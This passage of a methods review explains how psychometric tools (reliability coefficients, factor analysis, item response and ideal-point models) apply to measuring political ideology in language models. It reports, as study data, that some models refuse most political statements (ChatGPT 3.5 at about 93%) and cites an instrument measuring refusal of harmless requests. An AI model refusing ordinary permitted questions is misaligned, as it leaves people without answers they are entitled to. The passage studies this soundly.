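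Einwiller and colleagues pooled the ten repetitions from all 17 models into 170 rows. Four of the 17 were versions of Olmo 3 7B from different stages of training. The table shows α in both formats and ωₕ in the closed format. The mean correlation is approximate because it comes from solving the second formula for r.

| Questionnaire | Items | Reversed items | α, closed | Mean correlation, closed | ωₕ, closed | α, open |
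|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous World (DW) | 10 | no | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Short Scale (KSA3) | 9 | no | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Dogmatism | 40 | no | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Leipzig Study | 18 | no | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Collective Security | 12 | yes | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| General Authoritarianism | 22 | yes | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Authoritarian Personality | 46 | yes | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
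| Right-Wing Authoritarianism | 30 | yes | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Aggression-Submission-Conventionalism | 18 | yes | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Authoritarianism-Conservatism-Traditionalism | 36 | yes | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Autoritarismus | 41 | yes | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Fascism scale | 44 | yes | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Three-Dimensional (RWA3D) | 12 | yes | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
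| Very Short Scale (VSA) | 6 | yes | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Dangerous World (BDW) | 10 | yes | −0.20 | −0.02 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Eight questionnaires have an α above 0.7 in the closed format and seven in the open one. Having many items raises α considerably for some of them. The Authoritarian Personality questionnaire has an α of 0.86 with a mean correlation between items of only 0.12, because it has 46 items. For comparison, *Beyond Persona Prompting* gives a typical α of 0.50 to 0.85 for human personality scales with four or five items, which implies mean correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

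The four questionnaires without reversed items have the four highest mean correlations. This pattern would appear if some models agreed more readily than others, whatever the statement, because their answers to unreversed items would then be correlated. Reversing half the items cancels out this tendency to agree.

The two Dangerous World questionnaires, BDW and DW, allow a direct check because they contain the same ten statements, apart from trivial differences in wording. Five statements describe a dangerous world and five describe a safe one. BDW reverse-scores the five about safety, but the benchmark treats DW as having no reverse-scored items.

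Respondents with coherent views who agree that the world is dangerous should disagree that it is safe. If their answers correlated at 0.40 in the expected directions, α would be −0.74 without reversal and 0.87 with it. For the models, α is instead 0.89 without reversal and −0.20 with it. Rows with more agreement that the world is dangerous also tended to show more agreement that it is safe. One version offers five answer options and the other six, but that difference seems far too small to explain the gap.

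One item in the Very Short Scale praises young people who defy authority, and another calls for everyone to follow the country's leaders. After the first item is reverse-scored, α for the pair is −1.64, which implies a correlation of about −0.45. The correlation before reversal is therefore positive, so agreement with defiance tended to go with agreement with obedience.

Einwiller and colleagues suggest that scales with several factors, such as RWA3D and VSA, are less consistent because they are more complex. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, since KSA3 has the same three factors and an α of 0.84. Unlike RWA3D and VSA, KSA3 has no reversed items.

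A scale with a high α or a high ωₕ may still not measure one thing. General Authoritarianism has an α of 0.82, but only 28% of the variance in its total score comes from a general factor (ωₕ = 0.28). VSA and BDW have negative α but ωₕ above 0.5, probably because the R package the researchers used, psych, by default reverses any item that correlates negatively with the general factor before it calculates ω. If so, the ωₕ values for these two scales describe a different score from the benchmark's, because different items are reversed.

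### Does the expected structure fit?

Confirmatory factor analysis tests a structure that researchers specify in advance, such as three factors with four items each. It compares the correlations that this structure implies with those in the data. Einwiller and colleagues follow the convention that RMSEA, a measure of misfit, should be below 0.05 and CFI, a measure of fit, should be above 0.95.

No questionnaire met either standard in either format. In the closed format, RMSEA ranged from 0.11 to 0.26 and CFI from 0.27 to 0.91. The open format usually had a lower RMSEA, between 0.07 and 0.16. These figures are rough, especially for questionnaires with more than 40 items, because they are based on 170 rows from 17 models.

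In the closed format, a single factor came closest to explaining the answers for DW, the version with no reversals, but that factor was probably a tendency to agree. Even a good fit would not show what the factor is.

Einwiller and colleagues also compared the questionnaires with more realistic behaviour. They gave the models 1,000 writing requests on political subjects, and another model judged whether each response endorsed authoritarian views. Across 14 models, the share of authoritarian answers in the closed questionnaires correlated at 0.01 with the share in the writing tasks (95% interval −0.47 to 0.61). The share in the open answers correlated at 0.65 (0.02 to 0.91).

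With 14 models, the intervals overlap too much to establish which format predicts behaviour better. Still, the open format had the higher estimated correlation with behaviour despite having lower internal consistency (α) on 11 of the 15 questionnaires, so choosing a format for its α could be a mistake.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Human questionnaires might give poor results only because their items cover the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests this with 300 items written about how language models behave, such as whether they refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary disclaimers. The questionnaire is not political, but it shows how high α can be for language models.

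Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each in a fresh conversation. For the factor analysis, Contreras used half the runs and gave each run a weight of 1/15, so that every model counted once. A second analysis used only the models' averages and produced nearly the same factors, so run-to-run noise had not created them.

The five final scales covered responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They had 10 to 29 items each and α from 0.93 to 0.97, which implies mean correlations between items of about 0.45 to 0.59. None of the authoritarianism questionnaires reached the top half of that range.

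Part of the difference comes from the method. Contreras averaged over runs, which removes most of the sampling noise, and kept only the 100 of the 240 items that fitted the factors best. α was almost the same in the other half of the runs, but those runs came from the same 25 models, so they don't show how the scales would perform with new models.

The factor model again fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.65 for the more flexible version and 0.53 for the strict one. Scores on the scales also had little relation to behaviour. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings had a mean correlation of 0.09 with the models' own descriptions (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its interval included zero.

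Contreras wrote some items as scenarios with four possible actions. The models' ranking on these scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the agreement items meant to measure the same traits, with a mean correlation of −0.07. A scale can therefore be highly consistent within one format without measuring anything that carries over to another.

### Agreeing with both sides

A tendency to agree can also hide inside a political score. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built a measure of bias that makes it possible to see how. They calculated, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements, the share that a model agrees with minus the share that it disagrees with. The total is

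bias = (bias towards right-wing statements − bias towards left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 for a consistently left-wing model to +1 for a consistently right-wing one. A model that agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and disagrees with the rest has a left-wing component of 0.6. If it also agrees with 80% of right-wing statements and disagrees with the rest, its right-wing component is 0.6 too, and its total score is zero. A model that answers every statement neutrally also scores zero.

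The subtraction stops a tendency to agree from looking like a political position, as reversed items are meant to. But an impartial model and one that supports both sides can get the same total. Faulborn and colleagues describe GPT-4, which was close to the centre in this study, as impartial. The two components would show whether that description is right.

The researchers tested 11 models with 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. GPT-4 rewrote every statement once with the same meaning and once from the opposite political side. Each model responded to all three versions three times under each of ten different instructions, giving 88,110 answers in total.

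In one example, GPT-3.5 agreed that people who can work but refuse to shouldn't expect support from society. It also agreed that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The scoring puts these answers on opposite sides, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because someone could support generous welfare except for people who turn down work. Agreement with both a statement and its rewritten opposite is stronger evidence of inconsistency.

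### Do different questionnaires agree?

If two questionnaires measure the same trait, they should put the models in a similar order. Faulborn and colleagues compared the orders using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.60 for cultural issues and 0.71 for economic ones. The 11 models form 55 pairs, so the two questionnaires put about 44 pairs in the same order on cultural issues and 47 on economic ones.

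Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, audited 26 models with the Political Compass Test and two other online quizzes, 8 Values and SapplyValues. The Political Compass economic score correlated closely with the economic scores from 8 Values (0.92) and SapplyValues (0.91).

The libertarian-authoritarian axis of the Political Compass should match the SapplyValues authority scale, but the correlation between them was only 0.03. The axis correlated at 0.72 with the SapplyValues progressive-conservative scale. A "libertarian" score on the Political Compass may therefore reflect progressive views on subjects such as religion and sex more than opposition to state power.

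Two details make these correlations less certain. Sakhawat and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸ for the correlation of 0.92, but with 26 models it would be about 10⁻¹¹. The reported values fit around 70 rows, the number in a separate test of seven models with ten wordings each. If the correlations come from that test, they rest on only seven models and have the same problem as any pooled rows. The paper also gives the correlation with progressive views as −0.64 before aligning the directions of the scales and 0.72 afterwards, although reversing a scale can change only the sign of a correlation.

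The models also varied little, with 96% in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass. A narrow range of scores usually lowers correlations, so the link with authority might be stronger in a more varied group.

### Does low consistency mean that models have no ideology?

A researcher who finds a low α might conclude that language models have no ideology, only a collection of separate answers. This conclusion has some support in political science. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Philip Converse (1964) described a belief system as a set of ideas held together by constraint, which he defined as how well we can predict someone's other opinions from one of them. For example, we might expect an American who opposes expanding Social Security to oppose steeply progressive taxes too.

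Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with the general public. On four domestic issues, the average association between pairs of opinions was 0.53 for candidates and 0.23 for the public. If we treat these figures as ordinary correlations, a scale of the four issues would have an α of 0.82 among candidates and 0.54 among the public. Converse concluded that most people did not organize their opinions the way politicians did.

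Even if ideology is constraint and α measures constraint, a low α for a group is weak evidence that its members lack ideology. Converse wrote that constraint can be measured "at least as an average among individuals", but Rapoport (1978), in *Issue Voting, Cognitive Processes, and Rational Choice*, objected that correlations across people describe the electorate as a whole and do not show how constrained any one person is.

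The objection matters even more for language models because they resemble each other. Suppose 20 models each have a 95% chance of giving the left-wing answer to any of 18 economic items. Each will give about 17 left-wing answers, but the exceptions are random, so the expected α is zero. The models seem to show a political pattern, but their answers don't prove that one opinion depends on another, because each left-wing answer might be popular for its own reasons. A low α in such a uniform group is therefore not evidence for or against a connection between the opinions.

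If the models range widely from left to right and the researcher has averaged out the run-to-run noise, a low α suggests more strongly that the models' opinions don't line up along that particular scale. The opinions might still fit together in another way. Converse gives the example of the Shakers, a religious community that withdrew from the outside world. Visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers to reject new technology too, but the Shakers prized it and invented an early washing machine. A questionnaire based on the Amish combination of beliefs would have made the Shakers look inconsistent.

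People's opinions often don't line up in the expected way either. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) compared social liberalism with economic left-right position in 96 countries. The median within-country correlation was 0.01, compared with about 0.53 in the United States. These correlations are between two scales, not between items of one scale, but they show that a combination of views that seems natural to Americans is unusual elsewhere. We wouldn't conclude from this that people in most countries have no political views.

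The conclusion also depends on the definition of ideology. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) requires only that a model express relatively stable positions that researchers can place in the same space as those of human political actors. By that definition, a model can have an ideology even if its opinions don't depend on each other.

Converse's definition also has a dynamic side: a change in one opinion should lead to changes in related ones. Correlations from a single questionnaire can't show this, but an experiment could. For example, a researcher could give a model evidence that changes its answer on the minimum wage, then ask about unemployment benefits and trade unions in the same conversation. If those answers also differed from the ones the model gives after a conversation of the same length about something else, the opinions would be connected within that model,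 whatever α was for the group.

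## How item response models separate the statement from the respondent

A sum score counts every agreement the same, however mild or extreme the statement. Suppose one language model agrees that "private companies could run some public services" but refuses to answer whether "the government should sell every school and hospital". Another model refuses the first item and agrees with the second. Both have the same sum score because each gave one right-leaning answer, but the second model is probably much further right.

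Fixed weights, like those of the Political Compass Test, are only as good as the judgment of the people who chose them. An item response model instead estimates each item's properties and each respondent's position together from the answers.

### The two-parameter logistic model

The simplest version for political items has two possible answers, agree and disagree. In the examples below, agreement is always the right-leaning answer. The probability that a respondent agrees is

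P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The respondent has one property, the position θ, with higher values further right. The item has two properties, the difficulty b and the discrimination a.

The word "difficulty" comes from exams, where a hard question is one that only able pupils are likely to get right. A political statement has no correct answer, so b is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to agree or disagree. At θ = b the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/2. *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation* applies the same idea to the US Supreme Court, where the difficulty of a case is the position of a justice who would be nearly indifferent between the two outcomes.

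Discrimination, a, is how quickly the probability rises around that point. The slope of the curve at θ = b is a/4. The table shows three invented items.

| Item | a | b | P(agree) at θ = −1 | at θ = 0 | at θ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | −1.5 | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Extreme | 2 | +1.5 | 1% | 5% | 27% |
| Vague | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 50% | 62% |

Agreement with the mild item rules out little except the far left, while agreement with the extreme one is strong evidence that the respondent is on the right. The vague item divides respondents evenly but hardly separates left from right. An item can have low discrimination because its wording is ambiguous or because its topic is unrelated to the scale.

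### Estimating a position from a pattern of answers

Suppose two items have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second has a discrimination of 0.5. Model A agrees only with the first item and model B only with the second, so each has a sum score of 1.

For any position θ, we can calculate how probable model A's two answers would be. If the answers are independent once θ is fixed, we multiply the probability of agreeing with the first item by the probability of disagreeing with the second:

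L(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2θ)) × 1 / (1 + exp(0.5θ))

This function is the likelihood, and the position where it is highest is the maximum likelihood estimate.

| θ | Likelihood of A's answers | Likelihood of B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.013 | 0.264 |
| −0.86 | 0.092 | 0.334 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| +0.86 | 0.334 | 0.092 |
| +2 | 0.264 | 0.013 |

To find the peak exactly, we take the logarithm of the likelihood and set its slope to zero. Writing P₁ and P₂ for the probabilities of agreeing with each item, model A's position must satisfy

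2 × (1 − P₁) − 0.5 × P₂ = 0

At θ = 0.86, P₁ is 0.848 and P₂ is 0.606, so both terms are about 0.30 and cancel. Model A's estimated position is therefore about +0.86. Model B's likelihood is the mirror image, so its estimate is about −0.86. Agreeing with the sharp item is much stronger evidence for a right-wing position than disagreeing with the vague item is against it.

With any number of items, the condition is that

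sum of a × answer = sum of a × P(agree)

where the answer is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. For models that answer the same items, the estimate therefore depends only on a weighted sum of the answers, with the discriminations as weights. Model A's weighted sum is 2 and model B's is 0.5.

These weights do not depend on the items' difficulties. If all items have the same discrimination, as the Rasch model assumes, two language models that agree with the same number of statements on the same items get the same position, whether those statements are mild or extreme. A model that agrees only with the extreme statement has also rejected the mild one, which pulls its estimate back to the left, so this is not the same fault as the sum score's.

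Difficulty matters when models answer different items. Suppose one model answers two mild items, with difficulties of −1.5 and −0.5, and another answers two more extreme items, with difficulties of +0.5 and +1.5. All four items have the same discrimination. Each model agrees with one of its two items, or 50%, but the estimates are −1 for the first model and +1 for the second. Each estimate is the midpoint of the pair's difficulties, where the expected number of agreements is exactly one.

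Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, gives an example of how much the pattern can matter in a real test. She calculated an ability estimate for each of the 128 possible patterns of right and wrong answers to seven reasoning problems. The 35 patterns with exactly four right answers had estimates from −0.12 to +0.36. Their standard errors were between about 0.34 and 0.41, so even the largest difference between them was not much more than one standard error.

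Whether discriminating items should count for more depends partly on how the trait is defined. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that two AI models with equal accuracy on a benchmark can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. In their view, average accuracy and θ express different theories of ability, and neither is always better. If the statistical model is right, weighting items by their discriminations makes the best use of the answers. But the discriminations depend on what the answers have in common, so if language models differ mainly in how readily they agree with any statement, the items that best measure this tendency will get the largest weights.

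### Four answer options

Reducing the four options of the Political Compass Test to two would discard the difference between agreeing and agreeing strongly. Two common extensions of the two-parameter model keep that difference.

Samejima's graded response model treats an item with four options as three yes-or-no questions: is the answer at least "disagree", is it at least "agree", and is it "strongly agree"? Each question has its own difficulty, or threshold, but all three share one discrimination:

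P(option k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The thresholds must increase from b₁ to b₃. The probability of a single option is the probability of that option or higher, minus the probability of a higher answer. Samejima developed the model for exam problems with partial marks, but noted that it also suits attitudes, where the options express how strongly someone favours a statement.

The generalized partial credit model compares neighbouring options instead. Muraki's *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* uses the two-parameter formula for the probability of choosing option k when the choice is only between k and the option below it. Suppose a = 1, the three steps bₖ are at −2, 0 and +2, and a respondent is at θ = 0.5. The lowest option gets a value of 1, and each step up multiplies the value by exp(a(θ − bₖ)). The four values are 1, exp(2.5) = 12.2, exp(2.5 + 0.5) = 20.1 and exp(2.5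 + 0.5 − 1.5) = 4.5. Dividing each value by the total gives that option's probability.

| Answer | Graded response | Generalized partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 8% | 3% |
| Disagree | 30% | 32% |
| Agree | 44% | 53% |
| Strongly agree | 18% | 12% |

Both columns use the same a, the same three values of b and the same θ. The probabilities differ because the parameters mean different things in the two models, so we can't directly compare a threshold from one with a step from the other.

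In the partial credit model, each step is the position where the curves of two neighbouring options cross. With Muraki's steps of −2, 0 and +2, "disagree" is the most probable answer between −2 and 0. If the first step moves to −0.5, "disagree" is the most probable answer only between −0.5 and 0. Steps can also be out of order, and then at least one option is never the most probable answer. This could happen with language models that tend to jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

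Neither the graded response model nor the partial credit model can locate a threshold for an option that no respondent chose. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* when they fitted the graded response model to ratings by language models. A judge that uses only the ratings 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale provides data for two thresholds instead of four. The researchers chose the graded response model because the original partial credit model requires all items to have the same discrimination, a restriction that Muraki's generalized version removes.

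### Why precision differs along the scale

An answer that we could have predicted with near certainty tells us little about the respondent's position. Item information expresses this as a number. For the two-parameter model,

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the probability of agreeing. It is highest at θ = b, where it equals a²/4, so doubling the discrimination quadruples the maximum. If the answers are independent given θ, the information from separate items adds up, and the approximate standard error of the estimated position is

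standard error of θ = 1 / √(total information)

For model A in the two-item example, the first item contributes 0.515 to the total information at θ = 0.86 and the second contributes 0.060, which gives a standard error of 1.32. Models A and B are 1.72 points apart, but the standard error of that difference is √2 × 1.32 = 1.87. The example therefore illustrates the method but doesn't establish which model is further right.

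Adding items helps most when their difficulties are close to the respondents' positions. The table compares two questionnaires with 18 items each, all with a discrimination of 1.5. One has every item at a difficulty of 0, and the other has six items each at −2, 0 and +2.

| Respondent's position | Standard error, all items at 0 | Standard error, items spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
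| −2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 1.51 | 0.68 |

The first questionnaire is more precise for respondents near the centre and much less precise for those far from it. Classical test theory usually summarizes precision in a single standard error of measurement, which would hide this difference. The difference matters for language models because most models in the studies above score on the left. If a questionnaire's items mainly divide people near the centre of public opinion, it may be unable to distinguish one left-wing model from another.

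Keeping all four answer options also improves precision away from the centre. Samejima proved that splitting one option into two never reduces an item's information. For the graded response item above (a = 1, thresholds at −2, 0 and +2), recording only agreement or disagreement lowers the information from 0.30 to 0.25 at θ = 0 and from 0.27 to 0.10 at θ = 2. The advantage of four options holds only if "strongly" reflects the respondent's position and not a general preference for emphatic answers.

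If a model gives the left-leaning answer to every item, the likelihood keeps rising as θ moves left, so there is no finite maximum likelihood estimate. A common remedy is a prior, an assumption about how positions are distributed before we see the answers. If we assume a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, a model that rejects all 18 right-leaning items at difficulty 0 gets an estimate of about −1.8. But the answers show only that the model is far to the left, and the figure depends on the prior. The prior also pulls less extreme estimates towards the centre. In the two-item example, it would move models A and B from ±0.86 to ±0.37.

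The formula for the standard error treats a and b as known, but researchers usually have to estimate them from the same answers. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, criticize an earlier method in political science for this shortcut, which its own developers admitted was invalid, and instead use simulation to estimate legislators' positions and the properties of bills together, so that the uncertainty in each carries over to the other. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, avoid the shortcut with a faster approximation that averages over the possible properties of each bill. Its standard errors closely matched those from repeatedly simulating data and refitting the model.

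This uncertainty is a greater concern with language models because studies of them can have fewer answers per unknown. A one-dimensional item response model has one unknown for each respondent and two for each item. Clinton and colleagues give the example of a US Senate with 100 members and 534 votes, which has 1,168 unknowns and up to 53,400 recorded choices, or about 46 per unknown. A study of 20 language models and 62 two-option items would have 144 unknowns and 1,240 answers, or fewer than nine per unknown.

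### Fixing the origin, unit and direction

The answers alone can't determine where zero is, how large one unit is or which end of the scale is right-wing. The probability of agreeing depends only on a(θ − b), and many combinations of a, θ and b give the same value. For example, a respondent at θ = 1 and an item with b = 0 and a = 2 give 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. If we multiply all positions and difficulties by 10, add 50 and divide the discriminations by 10, the same respondent is at 60 and the item has b = 50 and a = 0.2, which gives 0.2 × (60 − 50) = 2. Reversing the signs of θ, b and a swaps left and right and also leaves the value unchanged.

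Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Clinton and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first is to assign positions to two legislators, such as −1 to the liberal senator Ted Kennedy and +1 to the conservative Jesse Helms, which sets the origin, unit and direction. The second is to give all positions a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, which does not set the direction. Lei and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, set the direction by requiring the Republican whip, a senior party official in the House of Representatives, to have a positive position.

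With the second convention, a position of zero is the average of the respondents in the study, not the political centre. If researchers test 20 language models that are all left-wing by human standards, some will still get positive scores. A score of +0.5 means only that the model is half an SD to the right of the average of the 20 models. Researchers need people's answers to the same items to find out where the centre of public opinion lies on the scale.

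The spacing between positions is partly a convention. Samejima notes that we can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others if we keep the order the same and adjust the response curves to match. So the data can show that model A is to the right of B and B is to the right of C, but whether the first gap is larger than the second depends on the assumed shape of the curves.

### The same equation in parliament

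Political scientists derived the two-parameter model from a theory of how legislators vote. In this theory, every policy has a place on a line from left to right, and each legislator has an ideal point, the policy they like best. A roll call is a recorded vote between two policies, usually a bill and the status quo. Legislators prefer whichever policy is closer to their ideal point, apart from some random noise.

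Let the legislator's ideal point be θ, the policy that follows from a yes vote y, and the policy that follows from a no vote n. Clinton and colleagues assume that satisfaction falls with the square of the distance:

satisfaction with yes = −(θ − y)² + noise

satisfaction with no = −(θ − n)² + noise

The legislator votes yes if the first is larger. When we subtract the second line from the first, the θ² terms cancel. Apart from the noise, this leaves

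2(y − n) × (θ − (y + n)/2)

This has the form a(θ − b) used in the item response model. The difficulty b is (y + n)/2, the midpoint between the yes policy at y and the no policy at n, where a legislator would be indifferent. The discrimination a is 2(y − n) divided by the scale of the noise, so a vote separates legislators more sharply when the policies are farther apart or the noise is smaller. If the yes policy is to the left of the no policy, a is negative.

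For example, suppose the status quo is at 0, a bill would move policy to +1, and the scale of the noise is 1. Then b = 0.5 and a = 2. A legislator at 0.8 votes yes with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.3)) = 65%.

The exact curve depends on the distribution assumed for the noise. Clinton and colleagues assume a normal distribution, which produces a very similar curve called the probit. Seo and colleagues use a different distribution, which produces exactly the logistic formula. Jackman (2001), in *Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, already described the link with educational testing as well known. But Clinton and colleagues' difficulty parameter, α, equals a × b in the notation used here, so difficulties from the two literatures are not directly comparable.

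The theory fits voting in the US Congress well. Clinton and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional model to all 1,073 non-unanimous roll calls in the 1999–2000 House of Representatives. The model correctly classified 89.9% of individual votes, and 1,007 of the roll calls separated legislators along the single dimension. Some of that accuracy comes from lopsided roll calls, where predicting that everyone sides with the majority is right for most legislators.

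The mathematics carries over from votes to questionnaires more easily than the theory behind it. A vote on a bill has two outcomes with definite policies, whereas a statement usually describes one position and doesn't specify what a respondent who disagrees would prefer.

### When one dimension is not enough

The item response models described so far assume that a single position explains how all the answers vary together. Suppose a questionnaire has ten economic and ten social items, all with a discrimination of 2. In each group, five items are mild (b = −1.5) and five are extreme (b = +1.5). Model C agrees with all the mild statements and rejects all the extreme ones. Model D rejects every economic statement and agrees with every social one.

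Both models agree with ten items, so both score exactly zero. Zero describes C well, since C is a moderate. But D is far left on the economy and far right on social questions, and zero describes neither position.

Unlike the sum score, the item response model can show that a respondent's answers fit the scale poorly. For a respondent at zero, C's pattern of answers has a probability of about 38%, and D's is about ten trillion times less likely. Researchers can check each respondent's pattern this way, then fit separate scales or a model with two positions per respondent. The check is less dependable if many respondents resemble D, because their answers would also change the estimated properties of the items.

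Even if one dimension fits well, it may reflect a tendency to agree rather than a political position. To check, researchers can fit the model without reversing any items and look at the signs of the discrimination parameters. On a left-right scale, left-wing and right-wing statements should have opposite signs. If all the signs are the same, the scale probably measures the tendency to agree.

### When answers depend on each other

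Local independence is the assumption that answers are unrelated once we know the respondent's position. It let us multiply probabilities in the likelihood and add up information across items.

Item response models assume that answers are independent once the respondent's position, θ, is taken into account, and repeating the same questions violates this assumption. Suppose a researcher gives a language model the 18 items with a difficulty of 0 four times at a temperature of zero, and it repeats every answer. If the researcher enters the results as 72 separate items, the calculated information quadruples and the standard error at θ = 0 falls from 0.31 to 0.16, even though the last three runs added no information. Near-identical statements have a similar effect, as does collecting all the answers in a single long output.

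Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate this assumption because wording, settings and context shift their answers systematically. Suppose the choice of instructions shifts a model's position on all 18 items together, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across wordings. The formula still gives a standard error of 0.31, but the error for the model's position across wordings is √(0.31² + 0.5²) = 0.59. Jo and Wilson therefore define ability as an average over natural wordings, assuming that the effects of the wordings cancel out.

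### Statements that both sides reject

The two-parameter model assumes that responses are monotone, meaning that the probability of agreeing always rises or always falls from left to right, unless the discrimination is zero. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, in *Ends Against the Middle*, give a statement that breaks this assumption: "I am fine with the current level of enforcement of U.S. immigration laws." Someone on the right may disagree because they think enforcement is too weak, and someone on the left because they think it is too harsh, so agreement is most likely in the middle.

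A monotone model can't represent this pattern. If respondents are spread evenly on both sides, it gives the item a discrimination near zero and treats the answers as uninformative, even though agreement is good evidence that someone is a moderate.

Unfolding models allow agreement to peak at one position and fall on both sides of it. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use the generalized graded unfolding model, which psychologists developed for moderate statements. It starts with four hidden answers: disagreeing from below, agreeing from below, agreeing from above and disagreeing from above. A partial credit model gives the probability of each. The probability that a respondent is observed to agree is the sum of the probabilities of the two agreeing answers, and the probability of observed disagreement is calculated the same way.

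Lei and Rodríguez build an unfolding model directly from the theory of voting by adding a second no position. A legislator can vote no because the bill goes too far or because it doesn't go far enough. In one version of their model,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a₁(θ − d₁)) + exp(−a₂(θ − d₂)))

Here d₁ and d₂ are the midpoints between the yes position and each no position, and a₁ and a₂ have opposite signs. If the yes position is at 0 and the no positions are at −2 and +2, the midpoints are −1 and +1, with a₁ = 4 and a₂ = −4. The probability of a yes vote is then 96% at θ = 0, 50% at −1 and +1, and 2% at −2 and +2. If one no position moves infinitely far away, its term disappears and the ordinary monotone model remains.

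Votes of this kind distort estimates in practice. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025) report in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* that a standard method ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the most left-wing members of the US House, as more conservative than 69% of Democrats. She had sometimes voted against her party's bills in protest, alongside Republicans who opposed them for other reasons. Their method keeps the monotone curve but identifies votes that don't fit a legislator's record and limits their influence. It moved her estimated position to the progressive wing of the party.

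For House votes from 1987 to 2022, Lei and Rodríguez found that their unfolding model fitted better than the standard monotone one, even after a penalty for its greater complexity. The gain may be smaller for questionnaires. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery gave ten immigration items to 2,621 people and compared their unfolding model with the graded response model. The two models' estimates of people's positions correlated at 0.94. The unfolding estimates correlated only slightly better with people's own description of their ideology (0.627 against 0.618), and the unfolding model predicted 45% of answers correctly, compared with 43% for the graded response model.

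When items are monotone, an unfolding model seems to give nearly the same positions as the standard model if there are enough data. In a simulation with 100 respondents and 400 monotone items, the positions estimated by Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's unfolding model correlated at 0.999 with those from the standard model. Most political questionnaires have far fewer items, however. Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025), in *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, let the data determine the shape of each curve, so researchers don't have to choose between monotone and unfolding models in advance.

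Researchers studying language models may not be able to tell that an item is two-sided. Suppose every language model in a study is between −2 and 0, and one item follows the unfolding curve above. Within that range, agreement rises steadily from 2% to 96%, almost exactly as in a two-parameter model with a = 4 and b = −1, so the item looks like an excellent measure of how far right a language model is. If the researchers later add a language model at +2, it will almost certainly disagree with the statement, and under the two-parameter model, that answer will be strong evidence that the new language model is on the left.

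## Fitting item response models to language models: refusals, reruns and small samples

Political questionnaires usually force a language model to choose an answer. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, let language models reply in their own words and fitted two item response models to the replies. One describes whether a language model takes a stance, and the other describes the political direction of its stances.

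### Six models and 105 statements

The researchers compiled 105 statements on US social and economic questions, such as abortion, taxes, pensions, migration and gun control, and revised them after comments from eight experts and peers. They used six models from two families. Three were ChatGPT 3.5 and two variants that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) to give left-wing or right-wing answers. The other three were LLaMA 3.2 1B, a small open model, and two variants of the same kind. The fine-tuned variants also had a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to follow progressive or conservative principles.

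Each model responded to each statement 105 times. Another language model, Mistral Small, sorted the replies into four levels of agreement and a fifth category, "prefer not to answer". The table shows how often each model's replies fell into the fifth category, and how many of the 105 statements are left in an average run once those replies are excluded.

| Model | Refusal rate | Statements answered per run |
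|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% | 8 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, tuned left | 0.42% | 105 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, tuned right | 1.66% | 103 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 47 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, tuned left | 3.54% | 101 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, tuned right | 12.56% | 92 |

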